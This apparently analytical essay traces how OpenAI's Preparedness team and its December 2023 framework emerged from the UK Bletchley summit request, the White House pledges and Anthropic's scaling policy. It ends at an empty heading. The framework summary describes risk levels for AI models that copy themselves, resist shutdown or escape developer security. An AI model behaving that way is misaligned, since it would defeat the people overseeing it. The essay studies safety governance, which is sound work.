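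Anthropic did slow down in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the company had told investors it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research, based on what it expected of future models. On 30 November, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that it had put off initial training of its next model until at least January. Amodei described Anthropic's recent safety measures as voluntary and called for legislation, so its leaders seem to have chosen the delay without the policy requiring it.

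Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and eight of the policies included conditions for halting development. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The law gives outsiders some means of enforcement, but each company still sets its own thresholds.

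## The UK's request for safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit

In September 2023, a few weeks before OpenAI announced its Preparedness team, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies by the summit on 1 November. The government asked companies to describe what they were doing, instead of asking for promises as the White House had. It listed nine areas, starting with "responsible capability scaling", its name for the kind of policy that Anthropic published that month.

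### From Sunak's meeting to Donelan's letter

On 24 May, eight days after Altman testified in the Senate, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK Government, 2023), lists the risks they discussed, from disinformation to "existential threats", and mentions voluntary safety measures the companies were considering. The three executives agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government unit with £100 million in initial funding.

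In June the UK Government announced that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety (*UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*). That month Sunak also said that the same three companies would give British researchers early access to new models (Morrison, *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*). If Sunak described the offer correctly, OpenAI had agreed, more than a month before its White House pledges, to let a government's researchers examine its models.

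Donelan opened formal talks with other countries and AI companies on 4 September. One of the summit's five objectives was to agree on measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer. The UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* named two main concerns: misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation mostly to other forums. The summit's concerns were much closer to the Preparedness team's work than the senators' questions about elections, copyright and children had been. Of the four risks OpenAI assigned to the team, only persuasion fell largely outside the summit's focus.

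The government renamed its unit the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. Donelan listed its advisers in a statement of 19 September, the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), but did not mention the request to companies. The advisers included Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center. A week later, the Center's evaluations team published its case for responsible scaling policies. The idea may have reached the government through Christiano, although no known document shows how the government came to it.

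Donelan's letter does not appear to be public, so its exact date and wording are unknown. Google DeepMind (2023) wrote that Donelan made the request in September, and referred to "the questions in your letter". Anthropic wrote in *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) that it had given the same answers in a letter dated 5 October. If Donelan wrote to all the companies at about the same time, OpenAI had at least three weeks to prepare its reply. It is unclear whether Donelan wrote before or after Anthropic published its policy on 19 September.

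The replies also give some idea of the letter's wording. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind all used the heading "post-deployment monitoring for patterns of misuse", while the government's published list has "preventing and monitoring model misuse". The three companies shared several other headings that differ from the published ones, so they probably copied them from the letter. Google DeepMind counted seven areas and the government counted nine, so the government may have added items or split existing ones. Capability scaling was probably on the list from the start, since Anthropic had answered that question by 5 October.

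### The nine areas

The UK government published the list on 27 October with a companion paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). According to the paper, many leading companies had already covered six of the nine areas in their July commitments.

| Area | What it concerns | In the July commitments? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Responsible capability scaling | Managing risks as models become more capable | No |
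| 2. Model evaluations and red teaming | Testing models for dangers | Yes |
| 3. Model reporting and information sharing | Telling governments and users about models | Yes |
| 4. Security controls, including securing model weights | Preventing theft and leaks | Yes |
| 5. Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Letting outsiders report weaknesses | Yes |
| 6. Identifiers of AI-generated material | Showing what AI has made or altered | Yes |
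| 7. Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | Studying dangers and ways to reduce them | Yes |
| 8. Preventing and monitoring model misuse | Detecting and stopping harmful use after release | No |
| 9. Data input controls and audits | Removing training data that could make a model more dangerous | No |

A company could answer questions 2 to 7 largely by reporting on its pledges. Misuse and training data were new to the list, but companies already did some work on both. For example, OpenAI investigated abuse of its products and filtered hate speech and spam from its training data.

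The first question, on capability scaling, was harder to answer because it concerned models that did not yet exist. A company could watermark its images or pay people to report bugs without accepting any limit on what it built next, but to answer this question fully, it had to identify the test results that would make it slow down or stop. The UK government said in its press notice, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, that several companies were already putting such a framework into action, but only Anthropic had published one.

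### How capability scaling would work

The press notice briefly described responsible capability scaling, in which a company would decide in advance which risks to monitor and whom to notify if it found them. It would also set the level of dangerous capability at which it would slow or pause its work until it had better safeguards.

The companion paper turned this into seven groups of practices. Companies would assess risks before developing a model and again before releasing it. They would then set "risk thresholds" and commit to safeguards for each one. They would adapt these safeguards to how people would use the model, and prepare to pause if the safeguards were not ready. They would also share their risk assessments with governments and other AI companies, and accept internal accountability and outside checks.

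In one of the paper's examples, a company wants to avoid deploying a model that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks. The company would first have to turn this aim into a test specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on the result. It might decide that a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards if it can break into a realistic copy of a business network in three out of ten attempts. Since a model can improve a lot between tests, the company might also set a lower threshold of one in ten as an early warning.

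If the model reached the warning threshold, the company would tell the government and introduce the safeguards it had promised, such as tighter security for the weights and closer monitoring of users. It would then assess the remaining risk, in case the safeguards were less effective than expected, and tell the government again before releasing the model. If it could not introduce the safeguards, it would pause development, deployment or both.

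The paper acknowledges that no set of predefined tests is likely to detect every risk reliably, so it suggests that companies also consider unexpected findings, expert forecasts and information from other developers. This is sensible, but it weakens the main advantage of a threshold, which is that outsiders can check it. They can check whether a model succeeded in three attempts out of ten much more easily than whether a company gave enough weight to a worrying forecast.

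Most of this resembles a responsible scaling policy, but the British version gives governments a larger role. Companies would consult them when setting thresholds and notify them when a model crossed one. OpenAI had little of this in September, since its Deployment Safety Board ruled only on releases and the company had no list of required tests. The request was therefore the clearest case that year of a government asking OpenAI for something the company did not have.

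### The status of the companion paper

The government described the companion paper as a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies. It did not recommend any particular combination of practices, left each company to decide which applied to it, and warned that some might prove infeasible or undesirable. It added in the press notice that the practices were not "government policy that must be enacted".

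The government also had no plans to make the safety policies compulsory soon. After that autumn's King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, Donelan told a UK parliamentary committee not to expect an AI bill in that session. A company that ignored the request risked little more than embarrassment, although that risk was greater than usual because world leaders were attending the summit.

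In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government later said companies had published their policies in response to the companion paper. This was slightly misleading, because Anthropic had sent its answers three weeks before the paper came out. Companies may have seen drafts, though, since the government said it had worked with them and with outside researchers throughout.

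### The companies' replies

The press notice of 27 October lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The UK Government page that links to the policies also lists Inflection, which was building a personal chatbot and seems to have joined late. The same seven companies had appeared with President Biden in July, except that the UK lists name Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, instead of Google.

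The companies' answers on capability scaling varied widely. Anthropic had its new policy, while Google DeepMind described a framework it was still exploring. Before training a model, it would assign the model a risk category based on its expected performance. During training, staff would check that the model was not performing much better than predicted. After training, they would apply the safeguards for that category, which only an expert committee could relax.

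Google DeepMind was also developing evaluations for biosecurity, persuasion and manipulation, cybersecurity, and autonomous replication and adaptation. OpenAI gave its Preparedness team almost the same list. Shared ideas among the companies' researchers are a more likely explanation for the match than the summit's focus, which doesn't explain why both lists included persuasion. Staff from both companies had worked on the "Frontier AI Regulation" paper, whose examples of dangerous capabilities included personalised disinformation.

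Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI's unfinished policy and said the two companies' replies should be read together. It said the Deployment Safety Board's processes dated from 2021, "well ahead of regulation or external commitments" requiring such reviews. OpenAI was therefore already reviewing the safety of its releases that year, at least jointly with Microsoft. Microsoft also supported an internationally coordinated licensing regime for highly capable models, as Altman had in May.

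Meta (2023) set no thresholds. Under the heading of capability scaling, it described its past safety research and its White House pledges. It said the pledges reflected what it had been building into its products for years, and that it looked forward to exploring at the summit what the next generation of models might need.

OpenAI responded with a policy it was still writing and a new team, Preparedness, to lead the work. The request gave OpenAI a good reason to announce something by the end of October, since having nothing to report would have looked bad when Anthropic had a finished policy. But the government had not asked for a new team, and OpenAI could have responded much as Google DeepMind did, by describing existing staff and unfinished research.

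### The rapid review

Within days, a group led from Cambridge had scored the replies. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 15 researchers compared six companies' policies with 42 practices in the companion paper. They gave each company two points for a practice its policy met, one for a practice it may have met and none for a practice it did not meet, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked each score. The review did not cover Inflection.

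| Company | Score | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Training data; it seemed to think the question was only about users' data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Capability scaling; its policy was still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | Capability scaling; it relied on OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Capability scaling; it had not published its policy |
| Amazon | 58% | Reporting and information sharing; for example, no mention of model cards |
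| Meta | 48% | Security of model weights and prevention of misuse |

OpenAI's score was a C on the reviewers' scale. They called its safety research excellent and its security slightly weaker than that of other companies. Their main complaint was that OpenAI had announced a team to lead work on its scaling policy without making clear whether the policy would include thresholds that applied during development, safeguards for each threshold, or preparations to pause. These are the main parts of capability scaling, the subject of the government's first question, so OpenAI's answer to that question as of 27 October was mostly a promise to develop a policy.

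A gap of one percentage point between two companies' scores is about one mark out of 84, too little to rank OpenAI below Google DeepMind or Microsoft with any confidence. Each practice was worth two marks if a company clearly met it and one if it "maybe" did. A company that "maybe" met all 42 practices would therefore have scored 50%, and Anthropic could have reached 82% by clearly meeting only 27 and "maybe" meeting the other 15. The reviewers also treated the list as practices that companies should be following, which the government had not said.

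No company invited outsiders to examine its training data, and none met the standard for responding to the worst cases of misuse, for example by quickly withdrawing a model. Every company met the standard for conducting research to advance AI safety, but the reviewers suspected that this standard was too vague to be very informative.

### What the request left out

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was more critical of the exercise. MIRI is a research nonprofit that regards smarter-than-human AI as a threat to human survival. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Soares called most of the government's requests fine but said some things were "glaringly missing", such as independent risk assessments. He proposed that panels of actuaries, specialists who calculate risks for insurers, estimate how much danger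 each company was creating. Otherwise, governments would have to believe every company that said it was being careful enough.

The companion paper recommended external evaluations and independent audits, but companies were free to skip them. Soares wanted their results to help decide whether a company could continue.

Soares also asked what would happen after a company found that it could not safely proceed. If smaller groups were only slightly behind, its pause would only delay the danger, and the government had described no plan for this. He wanted governments to limit the computing power that AI developers could use, monitor chips and stop the development of better ones, which no company could do through its own policy.

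Soares shared the critics' objection to the burden of proof in responsible scaling policies. He thought companies should not scale further without a very strong reason, but he saw naming conditions for a pause as a welcome first step.

MIRI judged none of the replies close to adequate, but Soares ranked OpenAI's second, behind Anthropic's. His colleague Matthew Gray, who had read the replies more closely, rated the two about equal and said the comparison would depend on what OpenAI's policy contained once it was published. Both ranked OpenAI higher than the Cambridge-led group had, partly because they were judging how seriously each company took the largest risks, while that group was checking each reply against the government's list.

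*On the UK Summit*, a more favourable commentary, called the publication of the policies "an excellent development" because outsiders could now compare companies and push for better policies or for government action. The assessment is fair, since the request made it easier to show that five of the six largest developers had no published rule for when to stop.

### The agreement on testing

About 150 people attended the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On the first day, 28 governments agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the risks of frontier AI and the need to cooperate on them. They also backed a scientific report on the subject, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

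The agreement most relevant to companies, reached on the second day, covered testing models before and after release. According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participating countries committed to developing their own ways of evaluating models, as far as their circumstances allowed. Participating companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. The summary does not specify what a government could do if a model failed a test.

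Participants postponed the stronger ideas. One was to presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, similar to what Gary Marcus had proposed to the Senate. Others were to give the voluntary commitments legal force and to let governments test models early in training.

A new AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the Taskforce, would run Britain's own tests. Sunak announced it on 26 October, the same day that OpenAI announced Preparedness. Donelan (2023) explained in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that developers' safety research had no common standard of quality, and that only governments could run some national security tests because these required very sensitive knowledge. She added that the institute was not a regulator. In a survey that the government published before the summit, most people in every country wanted independent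 experts to test powerful AI, from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore.

The prospect of government tests gives a company a reason to improve its own, but the summit's agreement came a week after OpenAI created Preparedness, so it could not have prompted that decision. The offer of early access that Sunak announced in June came early enough to have done so, but it was voluntary, and OpenAI was already planning better evaluations by then.

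### From Seoul to the present

Britain and South Korea held the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. There, companies from several continents agreed to safety commitments, and governments launched a network of AI safety institutes, according to the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024*. The companies' commitments covered the first of the nine areas the UK had asked about before Bletchley. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* explains that companies agreed to identify thresholds for "intolerable risk" and to be open with the public about them.

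Meta, which had offered no thresholds in 2023, later published a framework. The Center for AI Policy pointed out that this was not entirely voluntary, because Meta had committed to it in Seoul. Google DeepMind (2024) described its framework as broadly following "responsible capability scaling", the British government's term. By December 2025, all of the seven companies that replied to Donelan except Inflection had published such a policy, judging by METR's list. In response to the request alone, OpenAI had produced an unfinished policy and Google DeepMind a sketch. Most of the others published only after promising to do so.

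CIO Dive reported that in May 2026 OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework, which the company said was a response to California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

The British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, has become a regular tester of frontier models. OpenAI announced a formal agreement with its American counterpart in August 2024, nine months after Bletchley. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, which OpenAI published in February 2025, reports that both institutes evaluated the capabilities of its o1-preview and o1 models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) expanded its partnership with the British institute from testing to joint research, and agreed to share access to its proprietary models, data and ideas.

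## The announcement of the Preparedness team in October 2023

OpenAI announced the Preparedness team on 26 October 2023 in a post on its website and in its reply to the British government. Both mentioned the team alongside the company's promises to governments. This is the most direct link on record between the outside events and the team, although OpenAI never wrote that it had created the team because of those promises.

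### The blog post

OpenAI opened the post with its July commitments. It wrote that these covered many kinds of risk, "centrally including the frontier risks" that the UK summit would discuss, and that it had described its progress for the summit. It gave a different reason for creating the team, which was that frontier models could benefit all of humanity but also posed "increasingly severe risks". To manage the catastrophic ones, OpenAI said it needed to know how dangerous the models were when misused and what thieves could do with stolen weights. It was building Preparedness to reduce these risks as its models improved.

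The post does not show that the pledges led to the team, because OpenAI could have written the same post if it had planned the team for months and chosen the week before the summit to announce it.

Aleksander Madry would lead the team, which would connect capability evaluations with internal red teaming for systems from OpenAI's next models to artificial general intelligence. Internal red teaming was a change from GPT-4, for which OpenAI had relied heavily on outside experts with short contracts. The team would also track and forecast catastrophic risks in four categories: "individualized persuasion", cybersecurity, CBRN threats, and autonomous replication and adaptation.

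The team would also write and maintain a Risk-Informed Development Policy, which would set out how OpenAI tested and monitored its models, what protective actions it could take, and who would oversee the process.

Most of this was still to come in October, when OpenAI had a leader for the team, a list of risks and a plan to write a policy. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* reported on 18 December that the team had four members, including Madry, who expected it to grow to between 15 and 20. Without the summit, OpenAI might well have waited until it had more to show, but it also wanted to recruit for the team, which was a good reason to announce it early.

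The post was also a job advertisement. It launched a Preparedness Challenge, which offered $25,000 each in credits for OpenAI's models to up to ten people with the best ideas about how someone might misuse AI catastrophically. OpenAI planned to look for recruits among the leading entrants. It later reported hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages. The winning ideas included setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country, disrupting flight paths by radio and interfering with patients' doses of medicine.

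About 70% of entrants stressed that AI could make malicious people more persuasive. This partly supports OpenAI's choice of persuasion as a category, but the post had listed persuasion first, which may have influenced the entries. The July pledges were a partial precedent for the challenge. The White House text mentions "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" as ways to get outsiders to report weaknesses in AI systems, but OpenAI's contest asked for ideas about misuse in general. OpenAI did not point out the connection.

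### The reply to the British government

OpenAI's reply has nine headings, one for each area the UK Government had asked about, though in a different order. Most of the headings repeat the government's wording or come close to it. The clear exception is the first, on responsible capability scaling, where OpenAI used the name of its own planned policy. Microsoft (2023) kept the government's term.

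Under that heading, the UK Government wanted to know which risks a company monitored, whom it would notify and when it would pause. OpenAI specified only the risks. It promised that the policy would cover evaluations, protective actions and oversight, and wrote that it was "standing up a dedicated team (Preparedness) that drives this effort". This is the closest match between an outside request and the team's job, because the government had asked for a policy and OpenAI had given the team the task of writing one.

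OpenAI mentioned Preparedness again under the heading on research into risks, presenting it and Superalignment as two new teams. Superalignment predated both the White House pledges and the British request, so OpenAI was willing to answer a government partly by citing a team it had created for other reasons. It may have done the same with Preparedness.

The reply also shows that OpenAI had already kept its red-teaming promise once when it announced the team. The pledges covered any image generator more powerful than DALL-E 2, and OpenAI called DALL-E 3 its first major new model since signing. Before its release, OpenAI's staff and outside experts tested whether it could produce useful diagrams or visual instructions for making or obtaining CBRN weapons. They found minimal risk, because the pictures were inaccurate, the model refused some requests and an attacker would still need materials.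 OpenAI ran these tests with the staff and outside experts it already had, though an image generator is an easier case than a stronger successor to GPT-4.

### From Risk-Informed Development Policy to Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's reply now uses the name Preparedness Framework for the planned policy, but the original wording was different. On 31 October, MIRI quoted OpenAI's explanation of why it avoided the term "Responsible Scaling Policy", and the quotation uses the name Risk-Informed Development Policy. The blog post still uses that older name. Microsoft's reply to the British government, dated the same day as OpenAI's, refers to a "Responsible Development Policy". The name may have been unsettled, or someone at Microsoft may have got it wrong.

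Madry was using the new name by 6 December, so OpenAI probably chose it in the five weeks after MIRI's article. OpenAI also edited its reply at some point, but the reply still has its October date.

It may have changed more than the name. Under its first heading, the reply lists "chemical and biological threats, and autonomy" among the risks, which is close to the December wording. Further down, it lists CBRN and autonomous replication and adaptation, as the October post does. The reply is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI planned in October, but weaker evidence of exactly how it described those plans.

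### Madry's explanations

On 6 December Madry submitted *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023) to the Senate AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings between senators and outside experts. He wrote that the company had launched the team to "double down" on catastrophic risk as AI development accelerated across the industry. He wanted the debate to move from hypothetical scenarios to measurements and forecasts.

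Near the end he added that "this is also one more way" in which OpenAI was meeting its July commitments. The sentence follows a list of OpenAI's other safety work, including efforts to reduce bias, so "this" may refer to all of it. OpenAI repeated the sentence in its framework twelve days later. According to the sentence, the work helped to fulfil the pledges, which could be true even if the pledges had no part in starting it.

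Such claims are weak evidence about causes. In February 2025, for example, OpenAI listed the framework in a report on its progress with the commitments it had made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but it had published the framework five months before the Seoul summit.

Madry gave a fuller explanation to an audience of AI researchers three days after his Senate statement. In *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023), he described safety as a spectrum. At one end, Safety Systems dealt with bad people exploiting OpenAI's systems, and at the other, Superalignment dealt with "bad AIs doing bad things to people". Preparedness covered the rest, which he called "bad people doing bad things with AI".

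The jobs of Safety Systems and Preparedness sound almost the same in this account, but Madry went on to distinguish Preparedness by its focus on how the things bad actors could do with AI were changing over time, and what to do about it. The team would measure the current level of risk, track it and forecast it. He said that if a company discovered one day that its model was already doing something very bad, it might be too late to respond.

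Autonomous replication fits this scheme poorly, since a model that copies itself and resists shutdown sounds like one of Superalignment's bad AIs. In the December framework, OpenAI described autonomy partly as a danger from people, who could misuse such a model on a large scale in ways that were hard to stop. It also noted that a model would need autonomy to escape or improve itself, so the two teams' subjects overlapped.

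Madry told the researchers that OpenAI's systems were increasingly capable, that people were building them into more of society, and that the company needed to know whether this had changed the risks. He did not mention the pledges, the summit or the Senate. He also joked about OpenAI's decision to form a team: "In academia, you start a committee; in industry, you start a team." He had more reason to mention the pledges to senators than to researchers, so neither account settles why OpenAI created the team. But he gave the growing power of AI as a reason both times.

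### Where the four risks came from

The team's list of risks can be compared with three earlier lists: the subjects in the GPT-4 system card, the capabilities Altman suggested to senators as tests or thresholds for regulation, and the White House's red-teaming list.

| Risk | GPT-4 system card (March) | Altman's testimony (May) | White House list (July) | Preparedness (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
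| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | New biological agents | Biological, chemical and radiological | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Not among his examples | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion | Propaganda and influence operations | Manipulating behaviour or beliefs | No | Individualized persuasion |
| Self-replication | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
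| Use of tools and other systems | Yes | Not among his examples | Yes | Not a separate category |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Not among his examples | Yes | No |

The system card already covered all four of the team's risks, but it also covered many other subjects, such as privacy and economic effects, so the overlap does not explain why OpenAI picked these four. The team may have left out bias because the British summit focused on misuse and loss of control, or because Safety Systems already dealt with everyday harms at OpenAI.

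Persuasion is the most informative case. The White House left it out, and the summit's organisers left misinformation mostly to other forums, but Altman had raised it repeatedly in May. The Washington Times (2023) began its report of the hearing with his call for rules on AI tools that could manipulate people or help them make bioweapons. According to The Spokesman-Review, when Hawley asked how AI might sway voters, Altman said one of his greatest concerns was that models could provide "one-on-one interactive disinformation", which is close to the "individualized persuasion" on the team's list. OpenAI had already been testing GPT-4 for propaganda well before the hearing.

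The idea of listing persuasion therefore probably came from inside OpenAI, or from ideas it shared with researchers elsewhere, since Google DeepMind was also working on tests for persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, a change some critics pointed out to Fortune (2025). In May 2026 OpenAI included harmful manipulation in a separate document it wrote to meet specific regulatory obligations.

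The idea of self-replication as a risk seems to have moved from OpenAI to the government. After the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4, Altman told senators in May about OpenAI's "dangerous capability testing", according to Hendrix's transcript. He also proposed blocking self-replicating models that day, and outlets such as SecurityWeek reported the proposal. Two months later, self-replication was on the White House list.

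OpenAI had arranged such a test before any government is known to have asked for one. The White House may have got the idea from OpenAI, but it could also have come from the Center itself or from Anthropic, which also signed the pledges and later thanked the Center for advice on its own policy.

### The framework of December 2023

On 18 December OpenAI published a test version of its policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The framework kept the October categories, but renamed autonomous replication and adaptation "model autonomy" and widened it to include AI research by the model itself. For each category, OpenAI (2023) defined four levels of risk. The lowest, "low", means roughly that the risk is not yet a significant problem, and the other three describe what a model can do.

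| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much more productive, for example twice as fast at key tasks | Finds ways into well-defended systems, or carries out a detailed attack plan, without human help | Finds usable flaws in all kinds of software, or plans and carries out new attacks when given only a goal |
| CBRN | Helps experts create a known threat | Lets people with basic training create a known threat, or an expert develop a new one | Lets anyone create a known threat, or an expert develop a highly dangerous new one |
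| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Matches someone able to change opinion across a whole country | Can convince almost anyone to act against their own interest |
| Model autonomy | Completes varied chains of tasks and acquires resources, or does simple programming | Does open-ended research work that would be a significant step towards improving itself | Survives and copies itself with little instruction, escapes OpenAI's security, or does AI research entirely alone |

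OpenAI would score each model before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or lower in every category, and develop it further only if that score was high or lower. The score without safeguards would determine how well OpenAI had to protect the model against theft.

Suppose that, without safeguards, a new model can guide someone who has taken an introductory biology course through making a known biological weapon. That is a high CBRN risk, so OpenAI must tighten security and cannot yet release the model. OpenAI might train the model to refuse such requests and offer its full biological abilities only to trusted laboratories. It can release the model once further tests put the risk at medium, and can keep improving the model in the meantime.

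A model that could guide anyone at all would score critical. OpenAI would then have to stop making it more capable until safeguards lowered its score to high, though it could still work on making the model safer. OpenAI also required dependable evidence that a critical model would not start critical-risk tasks unless explicitly told to.

These limits went beyond what OpenAI had in place for GPT-4. Unlike the Deployment Safety Board, the framework could stop development as well as releases. OpenAI also planned to fine-tune versions of each model for particular kinds of misuse and test them without safeguards. It would run the tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Anthropic's policy allowed a fourfold increase between tests.

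Still, the levels left OpenAI a lot of discretion. A model that could acquire resources on its own, for example by completing paid tasks on a freelancing website, would be only a medium risk, so OpenAI could release it. OpenAI called its estimates of the medium to critical levels "speculative" and expected to revise them.

#### Who would decide

The Preparedness team would run the tests and send a monthly report to the company's leaders, the board of directors and a new Safety Advisory Group with members from across OpenAI. The group would assess the evidence and recommend what to do. The chief executive or a delegate would make the decision, and the board could reverse it.

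The advisory group had little power of its own. OpenAI's leaders appointed its members and chair, and could make decisions without consulting it. When Madry described the group in his December talk, an audience member objected that OpenAI employees were a biased selection. Madry agreed that groupthink was a danger and said that the group would also take outside advice, but that its purpose was to guide the company's internal decisions. Independent auditors would check the tests, on a schedule set by the advisory group or when OpenAI's leaders or board asked.

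The board was therefore the only body that could overrule the chief executive under the framework. This power was not new, since the directors had removed Altman a month earlier. The framework added a regular supply of documents about safety decisions, which the directors would receive without having to ask. That would have helped in the winter of 2022, when Altman reportedly misinformed them about the Deployment Safety Board's approvals.

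OpenAI may have decided the board's role late. Madry did not mention the board in his Senate statement, and in his talk he said the monthly reports would go to the advisory group and the leadership. By 18 December the board was among the recipients. Axios linked the framework to OpenAI's efforts to improve its governance after Altman's removal and return. But Madry may have left out the board's role, and he had already told the researchers that OpenAI was finishing the framework.

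### The parts that no government had requested

The British request covered thresholds, the safeguards tied to them and the readiness to pause, which formed the core of the framework. But the UK Government published the detailed version of its request on 27 October, a day after OpenAI had announced a policy with evaluations, protective actions and a governance structure. Anthropic's policy was an earlier public example, and OpenAI acknowledged in the framework that other organisations had published responsible scaling policies.

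Other parts came from OpenAI itself. Neither the White House nor the British government had asked it to set up a separate team. OpenAI also chose to give persuasion the same four levels as biological weapons. The White House had asked for tests of self-replication, and OpenAI added thresholds for models that could do AI research, because it feared a fully autonomous AI researcher could set off an "intelligence explosion".

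The British paper called for internal accountability, but OpenAI designed the specific arrangements, which included an advisory group whose membership rotated every year, an emergency procedure for fast-developing risks, and safety drills at least once a year. The drills would test whether staff could withstand "the pressures of our business or our culture", which suggests that OpenAI saw its commercial incentives as a possible danger.

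OpenAI gave governments a smaller role than the British paper had suggested. It promised to keep giving them access for testing, but its procedure for reporting risks included only its own staff, leaders and directors. Madry hoped other companies would adopt a similar approach, and told Axios that it could serve as a model for regulation.

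## How much the outside pressures explain

No outside event in 2023 required OpenAI to create the Preparedness team, and the company would have faced no penalty for not creating it. The British government came closest to asking for something OpenAI lacked, but it wanted a written policy, not a new team.

Organisations often respond to events that do not oblige them to act. Sociologists and economists have explained this in several ways, which lead to different predictions about what OpenAI and its competitors would have done.

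### Theories of outside pressure

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field come to resemble each other. They distinguished three kinds of pressure:

- coercive pressure, when an organisation does what a government or another body it depends on expects, whether or not a law requires it;
- imitative pressure, when an organisation that is unsure what to do copies one that seems successful;
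- professional pressure, when people with similar training and contacts bring the same idea of good practice to every employer.

The likeness between OpenAI's policy and Anthropic's still needs an explanation, because resemblance alone does not show what caused it. A hospital might appoint an infection-control officer because the health ministry expects it, because a famous hospital has one, or because its new nurses cannot imagine working without one, and the appointment would look the same in each case. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, points out that many later researchers treated resemblance as the reason practices spread, although DiMaggio and Powell had meant it as a possible result.

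A few years earlier, Meyer and Rowan (1977) offered a more sceptical theory in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that many departments and programmes exist because society regards them as proper, and that an organisation gains legitimacy and resources by having them, whether or not they work. Safety is one of their examples. As it becomes a public issue, organisations adopt the professions and programmes that go with it.

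Such a department can get in the way of the organisation's ordinary work. According to Meyer and Rowan, the usual solution is "decoupling", in which the department stays on the organisation chart but has little effect on daily work. Managers keep its goals vague, avoid serious inspection and make a show of confidence. The staff may still be sincere and work hard. The theory applies best where results are hard to judge, and preventing catastrophes is an extreme case, because a year without one looks the same from outside whether the safety team did excellent work or none.

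The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett offered a third explanation in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), that companies regulate themselves to prevent a law. If campaigners value a new law at $60 million, and getting it passed would cost them $30 million in money and effort, they will campaign for it. But if the companies voluntarily give them $35 million worth of what they want, the law would add only another $25 million. The campaign is then no longer worth the cost, and the companies face weaker rules than the law would have imposed. Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on toxic emissions from American industry and found that emissions fell faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, which is where companies had most reason to fear a law.

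The table applies these ideas to the events of 2023.

| Event | What it asked of OpenAI | How binding it was | Kind of pressure | What it may have affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate hearing | Testimony, then a list of tests a model must pass | Not binding, and no bill followed that year | Weakly coercive; many of the ideas were OpenAI's own | Little |
| White House commitments | Tests of each stronger model, and published results | Voluntary, with some risk under consumer law | Coercive; also a way to forestall or shape law | The form of the team, by making permanent testers more useful |
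| Frontier Model Forum | Comparable tests and confidential warnings | Voluntary | Professional; also a way to forestall law | Little, on the known evidence |
| Anthropic's policy | Nothing | Not binding | Imitative and professional | The form of OpenAI's policy, and perhaps its timing |
| British request | An account of its safety policies | Voluntary, but embarrassing to ignore | Coercive | The date of the announcement, and the team's job of writing a policy |

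A desire to forestall regulation explains the pledges and the Forum better than it explains Preparedness. Altman had asked Congress for a licensing system, the White House had already said an executive order was coming, and the British government was in no hurry to legislate. A small new team would have done little to change any of that. OpenAI may have hoped to influence the content of future rules, which fits Madry's suggestion that its framework could serve as a model for regulation.

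Coercion and imitation are harder to separate, because the British government asked for the kind of policy that Anthropic had just published. OpenAI would have written much the same document whether it wanted to satisfy the government or match Anthropic. The best evidence of imitation is in the second version of the policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) credits competitors in its footnotes. Its system of reports on capabilities and safeguards "parallels" Anthropic's, and its criteria for choosing risks drew partly on Meta's framework. Meta had started well behind OpenAI, having offered the British government no thresholds in 2023.

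### The same pressures at other companies

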